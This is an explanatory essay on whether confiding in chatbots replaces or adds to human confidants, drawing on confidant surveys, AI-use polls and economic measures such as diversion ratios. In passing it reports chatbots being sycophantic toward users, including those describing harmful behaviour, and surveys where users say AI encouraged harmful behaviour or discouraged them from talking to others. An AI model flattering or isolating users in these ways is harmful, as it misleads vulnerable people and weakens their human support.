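# Does Conversational AI Replace Human Confidants or Add to Them?

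## What a confidant does, and how many people confide in AI

A confidant is a person to whom someone tells private or important matters, such as a spouse, a sister, a friend from work or sometimes a stranger on a helpline. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have also begun to confide in conversational AI, software that converses in ordinary language. Some use companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI, which offer chatbots sold as friends, partners or characters. Many more use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which can help with a spreadsheet and a marriage problem in the same conversation.

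Researchers disagree about how confiding in AI affects human relationships. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may then never mention it to a friend, may talk to the friend with a clearer head, or may do what they would have done anyway. It is hard to tell which of these is common, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. The answer also depends on what a confidant does, since a chatbot could provide one part of that and not the rest.

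### The parts of the job

A good confidant listens, knows the person over years, disagrees when necessary, helps in practical ways, confides in return, and notices when the person needs help from someone else.

Chatbots do best at listening. They are available at any hour and have no friends in common with the user. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who had used chatbots for social or personal purposes in the previous six months, including people who only wanted amusement. Of these users, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

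Knowing someone over time is harder for AI. Many assistants can store details from earlier chats, so a job interview from March may come up again in June, but nearly all of that knowledge comes from the user's own account. Someone's sister may have met their husband and remember how the last quarrel really went. Even so, 39% of people in the Elon survey felt that AI understands them better than most people do.

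A chatbot can disagree honestly, but sycophancy, the habit of affirming what the user thinks or did, gets in the way. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found 11 language models 49% more sycophantic than people, even towards users who described harmful behaviour. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Companies can train chatbots to be less sycophantic, so sycophancy is a weaker objection to AI confidants in general than to the ones people had in early 2026.

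A chatbot can give practical help that takes only words, such as explaining a tenancy agreement or drafting a letter to the landlord, but it cannot sit with someone in a hospital waiting room or look after their children for the weekend.

A chatbot can only imitate confiding in its user. Some models produce stories about their own supposed experiences, and a user may enjoy them, but the chatbot takes no risk in telling them and doesn't need the user's discretion or comfort. One person in the Elon survey, who saw some likeness to friendship in these exchanges, said, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

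A chatbot can easily name a doctor or a crisis line, or suggest calling a friend, but a human confidant can also act. Another person in the Elon survey valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". The lack of consequences that makes it possible to share such feelings also means that nobody comes to check on the person.

### Counting confidants

To tell whether AI replaces confidants, we need to know how many confidants people had before it. The standard American measure comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running face-to-face survey of adults. In 1985 its interviewers asked people to look back over six months: "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" They wrote down first names or initials and then asked about each person. The answers do not show what people discussed, and when researchers asked people about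 their latest important matter, some mentioned getting a haircut. But the question identifies close and regular contacts fairly well.

The interviewers repeated the question in 2004. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the average number of names had dropped from 2.94 to 2.08. The share of people who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%, and the most common answer went from three names to none. Friends, neighbours and other non-relatives accounted for more of the loss than family did.

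The result, widely cited as proof that Americans had become lonelier, is probably wrong, at least in size. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), the sociologist Claude Fischer compared it with other answers from the same survey programme. In 2002, only 5% of people had no friend or relative they felt close enough to discuss personal problems with, although that question excluded colleagues and household members. In 2004 itself, 80% of those who named no confidant also said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives. The oddest change was among people who belonged to four or more kinds of organisation, where the share naming nobody rose from under 3% in 1987 to 14.9% in 2004. Fischer suspected that respondents were tired, because the question came late in the interview, after many questions about memberships. The survey's staff also found 41 people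 they had wrongly coded as naming no one, but correcting this only lowered the 2004 share to about 23%.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, agreed that the 2004 data contained too many reports of having no confidants. After they estimated and removed the false ones in each year, isolation still rose from 6% to 10%, and the average number of confidants still fell by about one. This is a serious reply, but it deals better with people wrongly recorded as having nobody than with tired people who gave one name and could have given three. Some interviewers in 2004 also recorded an improbably high number of isolated people, and the survey ran in an election period, when many took "important matters" to mean politics. Most tellingly, when McPherson surveyed 839 of the 2004 respondents again two years later, their answers were closer to those of 1985 than to their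 own earlier ones.

Confidants may have become modestly less common, but a collapse is unlikely. Most people still had confidants when chatbots arrived, contrary to the common story that chatbots replaced confidants people had already lost.

People often confide in others they aren't especially close to, though the GSS findings also encouraged the assumption that they take important matters to those they love most. In a 2013 study of about 2,000 American adults, the sociologist Mario Small found that some 45% of the people they confided in were not ones they considered personally important. For his book *Someone to Talk To* (2017), Small followed graduate students through the strains of their first year and found the same pattern. They talked to whoever was at hand or to someone who had been through the same trouble, and at times avoided family because family would worry or take it personally.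 One person in the Elon survey gives that reason for telling a chatbot about depression: "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry."

Small's finding that people often confide in whoever is available, rather than in those they are closest to, makes a chatbot a stronger rival to human confidants, because a phone is almost always at hand. It also suggests that AI would displace colleagues and acquaintances before best friends.

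### Loneliness, isolation and lack of support

Loneliness, isolation and lack of support are different conditions that often go by one name. Loneliness is the felt gap between the company a person wants and the company they have. Isolation is the objective state of having few people in one's life and seldom seeing them. Lack of support means having nobody to turn to when something goes wrong. A widower whose children visit daily may be lonely without being isolated, while a contented hermit is isolated but not lonely.

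Answers to the GSS questions that Fischer collected show that more Americans lacked support than lacked social contact. In the early 2000s, only 2% had no yearly contact with any friend or relative outside home and work. But 4% said they had no one to turn to first if they felt down, and 12% said they had no one from whom they could borrow a large sum.

Researchers mostly measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, first published in 1978. The current version has twenty questions about how often a person feels, for example, that they lack companionship, that no one really knows them well, or that there are people they can talk to. Answers range from "never" to "always" and score one to four points each, for a total between 20 and 80. Large surveys often use only three of the questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out, and feeling isolated. The scale doesn't measure how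 many people a person sees. Someone who chats with AI every night might score lower on it while seeing as many people as before, or fewer, so a study that reports only loneliness cannot settle whether AI has replaced anybody.

### How many people confide in AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for adults. Of 2,028 UK adults surveyed before a trial, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for most of this use (68%) and companion apps for very little (5%). The sample matched the census, but its members had signed up for a month of talking to a chatbot, so people who dislike the idea presumably stayed away.

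American figures are lower, and the questions were narrower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults said in February 2026 that they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share falls with age, from 20% of those aged 18 to 29 to 2% of those over 64. A YouGov poll reported by The Next Web found that 13% of US adults had shared with a chatbot a secret or problem they had told no human. Elon University classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", and 39% of those, or about 11% of adult internet users, had told AI things they would not tell others. Roughly one in ten American adults has therefore confided in a chatbot in a fairly strict sense.

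Confiding in AI is more common among young people. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup released a survey of some 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and some 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, about four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar share of companion users in a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life in 11 countries. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

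Although AI can be easier to talk to, 59% of respondents in the Elon survey would rather talk with friends and family, 11% would rather talk with AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Adults under 30 are the heaviest users, but in June 2026, 49% of them thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% thought the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026).

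The figures above are shares of people, whereas confiding makes up only a small share of chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, classified 1.9% of a large sample of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. These low percentages do not conflict with the shares of people, because someone who asks for recipes and code all month and writes once about a divorce has still confided. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so 1.9% came to about 340 million messages a week.

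### Reading the studies

Surveys like Gallup's question each person only once. Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warned that the data cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives.

In a panel study, the same people answer the same questions months or years apart, so the results can show which change came first. They cannot rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new city that leads to both loneliness and chatbot use. Panels also lose members, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. McPherson's second round in 2006 reached 57% of the original group.

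A randomised trial deals with the third cause by assigning treatments by chance. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference at the end comes from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 participants to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a bond. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. The four weeks of conversations brought no discernible gain in psychosocial health. Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, it can show the effects of a warmer chatbot or more sessions, but not how a chatbot compares with a friend.

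Studies usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on a scale. The effect is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD. In the GSS, the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, a drop of 0.86, and the SD in both years was about 2, so the effect is about 0.43 SD. On a bell-shaped scale, a drop of that size would move a person from the middle of a hundred people to about 33rd from the bottom. A drop of 0.1 SD would move them to about 46th, and on the UCLA scale, where the SD is often near ten points, it equals about one point. An effect size doesn't show what caused the difference. A drop of 0.43 SD would be a large effect for most social programmes, but much of the GSS drop probably came from the 2004 interview.

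## Substitute, complement or addition

In everyday use, a substitute does the job about as well as the original. In economics, the term depends only on what people do, so margarine is a substitute for butter if people buy less butter when margarine gets cheaper. A chatbot could therefore be a much worse listener than a friend and still take the friend's place, as instant coffee takes the place of better coffee on busy mornings.

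Even careful researchers mix up the two senses. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. They call AI a complement for people who have support but find it hard to open up to others, and a substitute for people who have no care. In the economic sense, AI is a substitute for the second group only if they would otherwise have found care. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether AI displaced other support or filled a gap.

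### The price of confiding

For economists, two goods are substitutes if a fall in the price of one leads people to buy less of the other, and complements if it leads them to buy more, as cheap printers sell ink. The cross-price elasticity measures how strong the link is:

$$\text{cross-price elasticity} = \frac{\%\text{ change in confiding in people}}{\%\text{ change in the price of confiding in AI}}$$

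Most chatbots cost little or nothing, so "price" has to include more than money. The economist Guy Aridor argues in Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023) that the price of a free app can include attention, poor quality and lost privacy. The price of confiding is mostly effort, waiting and embarrassment.

Confiding in people also has drawbacks, which account for many of the reasons people give for choosing AI. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. About a third had no professional or peer available at that moment, a third feared judgement, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 62% cited fear of burdening or worrying someone as a reason, twice the share who said they could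 not afford professional help. Respondents to a seven-country survey, *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), rated round-the-clock availability as the greatest benefit.

Confiding in AI can also be embarrassing or upsetting. One of Ajmani's respondents found it "too embarrassing" to admit using AI for trauma, and one of Varadarajan's felt worse each time ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. Confiding in AI therefore becomes easier when chatbots remember more or the stigma fades, even if the subscription price stays the same.

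Suppose a woman confides in people 20 times a week and in AI 10 times. A new voice mode halves the price of confiding in AI, and she now confides in people 19 times. Her human confiding fell by 5% and the price by 50%, so the elasticity is −5 divided by −50, or +0.1, which makes AI a weak substitute for her. For comparison, a textbook figure for butter when the price of margarine changes is about 0.8. If she had confided in people 21 times instead, the elasticity would be −0.1 and AI would be a weak complement. If she had stayed at 20, it would be zero, and her extra AI conversations would be an addition.

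Nobody can really say that embarrassment has halved, so the size of an estimate based on it means little. The sign is more useful because it doesn't depend on the units. If making it easier to confide in AI leads people to confide less in each other, all else equal, AI is a substitute.

### The diversion ratio

The Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines the diversion ratio as the fraction of a product's lost sales that would go to a particular rival. For confiding, it is the share of AI conversations that would otherwise have been with another person. The talkative woman's AI conversations rise from 10 to 20 a week when the price halves. She has one fewer with people, so the diversion ratio for the ten new ones is 10%. Without AI, she might have put the other nine in a diary, typed them into a search engine or kept them to herself.

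A quieter man confides in people only twice a week. His AI conversations also rise from 10 to 20, and he also has one fewer with people. His diversion ratio is 10% too, but he now confides in people half as often, and his elasticity is +1. An AI company could still truthfully say that nine in ten of his new conversations did not replace a conversation with a person.

The diversion ratio equals the cross-price elasticity divided by AI's own-price elasticity (how strongly AI use responds to its own price, ignoring the minus sign), times the number of human conversations per AI conversation before the price change. Both people doubled their AI use when the price halved, so the own-price elasticity is 2. Her diversion ratio is 0.1 ÷ 2 × 20/10, and his is 1 ÷ 2 × 2/10, so both equal 0.1. Because AI conversations are so easy to have, people can have a great many of them, and even a low diversion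 ratio can then mean a serious loss of human contact.

Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, treat diversion as an experiment that makes a product less attractive, then counts who leaves and where they go. They show that raising the price, lowering the quality and removing the product give different measures. One reason is that a small annoyance drives away only people who hardly cared about the product, while removal also affects its most devoted users. People who would quit a chatbot over a small annoyance probably have someone else to call, so making it slightly worse might send a larger share of its conversations back to people than shutting it down would.

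A cheaper method is to ask people what they would have done otherwise. Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis (2022), in *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data*, give the example of asking car buyers what they would have bought instead of a Camry. The equivalent question here is "If you hadn't told the chatbot, whom would you have told?" In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025), a poll of 353 people, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to about their mental health if they lost access to chatbots, and 17% said they would not. The 74% is not a diversion ratio, because many people have someone they could talk to but would not have told.

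A chatbot can also take time away from friends without resembling one. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid randomly chosen users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones. Of the time people took away from Facebook, 39% went to offline activities and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat, the apps most like it. Offline life takes up so much of the day that it absorbs a large part of any time freed up. The researchers were working for Meta in an antitrust case, and a finding of broad competition helped the company. However, Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, also found a large shift to offline activities after blocking Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones.

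### One conversation, one relationship, or everyone's

Suppose a man is furious with his sister over their mother's care. He complains to ChatGPT for half an hour instead of making an angry phone call, so AI has replaced a conversation. On Sunday he calls her in a better temper, and they talk properly for the first time in months, so AI has also strengthened the relationship. A researcher who counted calls only on the first evening would have recorded the lost call and missed the later benefit.

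His wider network may also have changed. Before chatbots, he might have complained to a colleague over lunch, and those complaints may have been most of what the two had in common. His tie to his sister grows stronger while his tie to the colleague fades. Mario Small found that people often confide in whoever is at hand, so this kind of loss could be common, and people might hardly notice it. In other cases the close relationship itself suffers. One young woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

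When many people confide in AI, the effects on each person depend on what others do. Someone who would have listened may have valued being asked and might have confided in return, and a study that follows only chatbot users misses the effect on that person. Taking AI away from one person also won't bring back friends who are busy with their own chatbots. Goodman and colleagues cite a similar result for social media, in which the value people placed on other apps rose more if everyone was to lose TikTok than if they alone were to give it up.

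### How AI could replace human confiding, and how it could add to it

There are at least five routes to substitution.

1. AI can take up time that people would have spent together. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who engaged more with chatbots reported less time with others in person, although a lonely month could produce both. Researchers tested this displacement hypothesis, and its opposite, stimulation, on earlier technologies.
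2. It can remove the occasion. Intimate conversations often start as something else, such as a lift home or a question about a rash. If a chatbot answers the question, the rest of the conversation never happens.
3. It can meet the need. Someone who has told the story once may not feel the urge to tell it again. Some 44% of Ajmani's respondents used the chatbot to vent.
4. It can change expectations, so that friends, who get tired and have problems of their own, come to seem like hard work. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that a month of daily personal chats moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans.
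5. It can leave fewer people available to listen. If most of someone's friends take their troubles to a chatbot, they may lose the habit of trading troubles, and this affects people who never use AI.

AI could also lead people to confide more in each other, most directly by letting them rehearse. Some of Ajmani's respondents practised difficult conversations with a chatbot or asked it how to put their feelings into words. Rehearsal doesn't always bring people closer, though. One respondent used ChatGPT to decide to end a friendship and then to write the message that ended it. Practice can also help the listener. In a randomised experiment, 968 American adults had conversations about other people's troubles, some with personal feedback from an AI coach. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that the practice helped people express empathy,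 which could make them better confidants.

AI could also give people enough relief to reach out to others. One of Ajmani's respondents was too distressed at night to do much, calmed down with the chatbot's help and called their regular therapist in the morning. Among all respondents, 20% went on to seek professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have sought this support without the chatbot.

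Relief is also the third route to substitution, but its effect on human contact depends on whether something was stopping the person from reaching out. Relief removes the reason to call a friend if distress would have prompted the call, but it may remove the obstacle if shame was preventing it. The same chatbot answer could therefore be a substitute for one user and a complement for another.

Finally, a chatbot can suggest that people talk to someone else. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were more common but had no detectable link with contacting anyone. These findings rely on people's memories in a single survey, and those who already had a friend in mind may have led the chatbot to make the suggestion.

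### Four hard cases

Talking to a chatbot in the middle of the night can replace a conversation with a person the next day. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* (2026), an account of a survey of 4,600 Europeans, opens with the contrast between a therapist, who doesn't take calls at 3 a.m., and a chatbot, which is available then. A widower who can't sleep might talk to a chatbot about his wife at that hour. He wouldn't have woken his daughter, so the chat didn't replace a conversation with her that night, but he might have told her about the bad night over breakfast. If he now feels no need to, AI has replaced that conversation. A researcher would have to follow him for days to find out whether it had.

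When a teenager tells a chatbot something and doesn't tell a parent, the chatbot often may not be replacing the parent, because plenty of teenagers wouldn't have told the parent anyway. One adult in Ajmani's study turned to AI because they had not come out and lived among people they described as homophobic. A teenager in that position might otherwise tell no one. Another might otherwise tell a best friend, in which case AI has replaced the friend but not the parent. A third may tell the chatbot first and the parent a week later.

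Someone might use AI to rehearse telling their spouse about a secret debt. AI is a complement if the rehearsal gives them the courage to confess, and a substitute if it makes them feel that they already have. But they may have been going to confess anyway, and the rehearsal helps them do it kindly and without excuses. The elasticity is then zero because the number of conversations hasn't changed, even though AI has helped the marriage. Both the elasticity and the diversion ratio are based on the number of conversations and don't reflect how well they go, unless a researcher measures quality separately.

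In the occasion route, AI displaces human confiding by removing an occasion for it. For example, a man might ask AI for a recipe instead of calling his mother. The request isn't a confidence by the strict definition, but he might have mentioned during the call that he wasn't sleeping. A study of emotional conversations with AI would miss this because it wouldn't include the recipe request. Some of the displacement may therefore come from the 98% of ChatGPT messages that aren't about relationships or personal reflection.

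### Substitution and harm

Whether AI replaces a conversation and whether the person is worse off for it are separate questions. If a woman's only confidant is a partner who uses what she tells him against her, and she starts telling a chatbot instead, the diversion ratio is high and she is safer. Milder versions are common. One of Ajmani's respondents, whose boyfriend was their only support, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI." A complement can also do harm, for instance when a chatbot persuades someone to open up again to a person who mistreats them. Varadarajan and colleagues warn that chatbots should not assume a relationship is safe.

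A friend who has taken a call every night for a month may be exhausted and close to giving up, and moving half of the calls to a chatbot could save the friendship. Users in *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, described AI as a place for talk that might otherwise strain their relationships. One of Varadarajan's participants, who used AI to calm down from panic attacks to avoid burdening others, said it had not replaced human support.

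However, the user is guessing how tired the friend is. Varadarajan and colleagues point to experiments in which people overestimated how inconvenient helping would be for others and underestimated how willing others were to help. Those experiments did not involve mental health crises, so the user's guess may sometimes be right. But a person who takes every problem to a chatbot gives their friends no chance to show that they are willing to help.

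AI can do harm even when it doesn't replace a human confidant. In the same survey, 54% said that AI had at least once encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among people with active suicidal thoughts in the past year, the share was 67%. About one in six participants said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of those had thought about suicide in the past year. Some of them may have had nobody to confide in before, so AI would have replaced no one, but nobody else would have been there to notice if it gave a dangerous answer.

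## What would have happened without the AI

To call AI a substitute, a complement or an addition is to make a claim about something that didn't happen. Suppose a woman loses her job, tells ChatGPT about it at eleven at night, and feels calmer by midnight. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between how she felt at midnight and how she would have felt at midnight without it:

$$\text{effect of AI} = \text{outcome with AI} - \text{outcome without AI}$$

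The second outcome is the counterfactual. Nobody, including her, can observe it, because she lived through the evening only once. Without the AI, she might have phoned her sister, fallen asleep early or lain awake until four.

People often compare how someone felt before and after a chat. In Elon University's survey, 77% of users said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI. But people tend to open a chatbot when they feel bad, and many of them would have felt somewhat better an hour later whatever they did. Longer studies can have the same problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which participants became less lonely and spent less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the time of year caused both changes.

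### A hundred conversations

The numbers in this example are invented. One hundred people each talk to a chatbot about something that troubles them. Without the chatbot, 50 of them would have told nobody, 30 would have told a friend, 15 would have scrolled through their phones and 5 would have called a helpline. On a single scale of benefit, talking to the chatbot scores 2, talking to a friend 5, calling a helpline 4, and telling nobody or scrolling 0.

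$$\text{with AI: } 100 \times 2 = 200 \qquad \text{without AI: } 30 \times 5 + 5 \times 4 = 170$$

The net benefit of the chatbot is +30. A before-and-after comparison would have credited it with all 200.

The average also combines gains for some people with losses for others. The 65 people who would have kept quiet or scrolled gained 130 points in total, while the 35 who would have talked to a person lost 100.

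If 40 of the hundred would have told a friend and only 40 would have told nobody, the total without AI rises to 220 and the net benefit falls to −20. The net benefit is zero when 36 would have told a friend, because 36 × 5 + 20 = 200. The chatbot gives the same answers in every case, but whether it does good or harm overall depends on what a few people in a hundred would have done without it.

The scores matter just as much. If a talk with a friend were worth 6, the original +30 would fall to zero. If it were worth 3 because the friends mostly gave unwelcome advice, the result would be +90. Where the only alternatives are a friend and silence, AI does good overall as long as the diversion ratio is lower than the benefit of an AI conversation divided by the benefit of a talk with a friend, which here is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A better chatbot can therefore draw more conversations away from friends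 before it does net harm, at least if only one evening's benefit counts.

### The access argument

Defenders of AI confidants usually compare them with silence. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. At the moment they want to talk, many people have nobody to talk to.
2. Some relief is better than none.
3. So AI adds to the support people get.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues make much of the case for the first two steps in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). The four, three psychologists and a philosopher, had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agreed that human empathy is in short supply because it is hard work. People tire of it, avoid offering it to strangers and favour their own group. In their informal tests, ChatGPT expressed empathy as readily at the end as at the beginning, and equally for different groups. They also cited research in which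 people who opened up to a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who opened up to a person. They set aside whether AI can really feel empathy, since someone may feel heard either way.

Companies also have an interest in the argument. The idea for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, and the paper presents companion apps as an alternative for people who have no human company.

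The first premise is true of some people, but "nobody to talk to" covers very different situations. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes people who feel "unable or unwilling" to seek support from others, and the access argument applies most clearly to those who are unable. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, while far more were afraid of being a burden. About 71% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had all used AI in a crisis, but they often had friends and family available, and just over half had never tried a helpline. In the seven-country survey, *Use of AI for emotional support*, people who used AI this way were more often married and better off than those who didn't.

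Still, a person can have a doctor and a family and be unable to confide in them. About a fifth of Varadarajan's participants feared what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, and nobody else could have watched him if a doctor had admitted the participant to hospital. Without the AI, this person may well have told no one.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of people with nobody to talk to isn't fixed. Whether someone has a friend available in June depends partly on whether the two of them talked in April. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that AI will stop people from seeking empathy and from giving it. If that is right, the first premise will become truer over time, but defenders will be citing a shortage that AI helped create. This is only a prediction, though, and people had nights when nobody was awake to listen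 long before chatbots existed.

The second premise holds if tonight's relief has no later effects. Suppose, in the invented example, that a man who would have told nobody gains 2 points from the chatbot, but because he feels better, he skips a talk with a friend the following week that would have been worth 5. He ends up 3 points worse off. If more than 40% of such people did the same, the group's whole gain would disappear. One of Varadarajan's participants, who had found it hard to stop using AI, admitted to having "pushed people away with the excuse of not wanting to burden them". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the similar worry that people who rely on AI carers may see less of other people even where human contact is available.

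A friend also provides more than relief. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. A friend who stays on the phone until one in the morning gives up sleep, and the caller learns that she would probably do it again. An hour with a chatbot is no evidence of who will help in the next crisis, because the chatbot gives up nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues accept part of this objection, warning that people who get used to tireless empathy may think less of limited human empathy, and that AI could then worsen the loneliness it was supposed to relieve.

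Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only for conversations that would otherwise not have taken place. In the invented example, it doesn't cover the 35 people who would have talked to a friend or a helpline. The access argument supports letting a chatbot answer someone at three in the morning, but it gives little reason to believe that chatbots don't replace anyone, because it assumes that no one else was available.

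### Compared with what

Confiding in no one is one of at least five alternatives to compare with confiding in AI. The table shows their scores, which use the invented numbers and also assume that a better-designed chatbot would be worth 3.

| AI compared with | Average benefit of the alternative | Gain or loss from AI, per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +2 |
| A friend | 5 | −3 |
| Another activity, such as scrolling | 0 | +2 |
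| A better-designed AI | 3 | −1 |
| A world where nobody has such AI | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Studies compare companion chatbots with different alternatives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research in which the chatbots relieved loneliness more than YouTube videos or journaling, about as much as talking with a stranger, and less than daily texting with another student. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika with daily word games. Each comparison is legitimate, but a headline such as "AI reduces loneliness" means little unless readers know which one the researchers chose.

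For someone deciding whether to open a chatbot tonight, the right comparison is with what they would actually do instead. They might call a particular friend, who may be asleep or bad at listening, or they might do nothing. The comparison should not be with an ideal confidant, or with silence if the person would have called someone by the weekend. A user deciding about one evening can treat their friends' availability as fixed, but someone forming a habit of taking every worry to AI cannot, because after a year the habit will have affected which friends still call.

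A company choosing between two chatbot designs needs to compare one AI with another, because its customers will use one or the other. The useful experiment gives each version to a random half of the customers and measures, among other things, how much they talk to people afterwards. One trial compared warmer and colder chatbots in this way.

When a company tests two designs against each other, the winner may still keep people from their friends, only less than the loser does. So a company deciding whether to build a companion for teenagers, or whether to send a message at nine in the evening saying that the character misses the user, has to ask what the person would otherwise be doing then. Companies have a reason to prefer to compare their products with nothing, since almost any product passes that test.

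A law affects many people at once, so the last comparison in the table applies, in which a user's friends have no chatbots either and may be freer to listen. The second version of the invented example can be read this way. Perhaps 30 of the hundred would tell a friend if they alone lost AI, and 40 would if everybody lost it. The net benefit would then be +30 from the individual's point of view and −20 from the legislator's. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes the related point that effects on the people around a user may appear only over long periods and at large scale, which makes them hard to detect.

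Friends would be freer in a world without chatbots, but they would also get all the calls that chatbots now take, and some would tire of listening. If only 25 people in the hundred then found a friend willing to listen, the net benefit of AI would be +55. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the sign of the last row in the table is a guess.

Laws also rarely remove a technology altogether, so the realistic alternative to today's chatbots is a world with a particular rule and whatever people do to get round it. A design rule would mean better-designed AI from every company, while a ban would leave some users without a chatbot and lead others to switch to a different one.

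### Asking people what they would have done

All of these comparisons depend on the diversion ratio, which the example simply made up. Several surveys give some idea of the real figure.

In Verasight's poll, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to, but this measures who was available rather than what people would have done without the AI. The figure combines 53% who reported a strong network of friends and family with 22% who routinely saw a professional, and someone who sees a therapist may still have nobody to talk to between sessions. Another 8% said they didn't use chatbots for mental health, although the poll was of people who had, so some respondents were probably not reading closely.

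Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether AI "substitutes for some support I would otherwise seek" from another person or a professional. Among those receiving care, 56% agreed, compared with 81% of those without care. The higher figure is a problem for the access argument, which mainly concerns people without care, but they may have meant support they would have looked for and not found. The word "some" also makes the answers hard to use, because a person who would have taken one in fifty of their AI conversations to a friend could truthfully agree.

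Teenagers' reports of choices they have already made are slightly stronger evidence. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's media use. A third said they had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. This shows that some teenagers substitute AI for people, but not how often they do it.

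Other survey questions sound similar but don't measure what people would have done without the AI. Elon University asked users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. This measures attachment, and a person can badly miss a chatbot that replaced nobody. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) surveyed LGBTQ+ people about what had led them to a chatbot "rather than another resource". The answers give reasons for choosing AI, but someone who avoids a friend tonight for fear of judgement may still tell that friend next week.

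A better question would ask about one recent conversation: "Think of the last thing you told a chatbot. If the chatbot had been down that evening, what would you have done in the next 24 hours?" The possible answers should include telling nobody, and a follow-up should ask whether the person has since told a friend. People would still be guessing about what they would have done.

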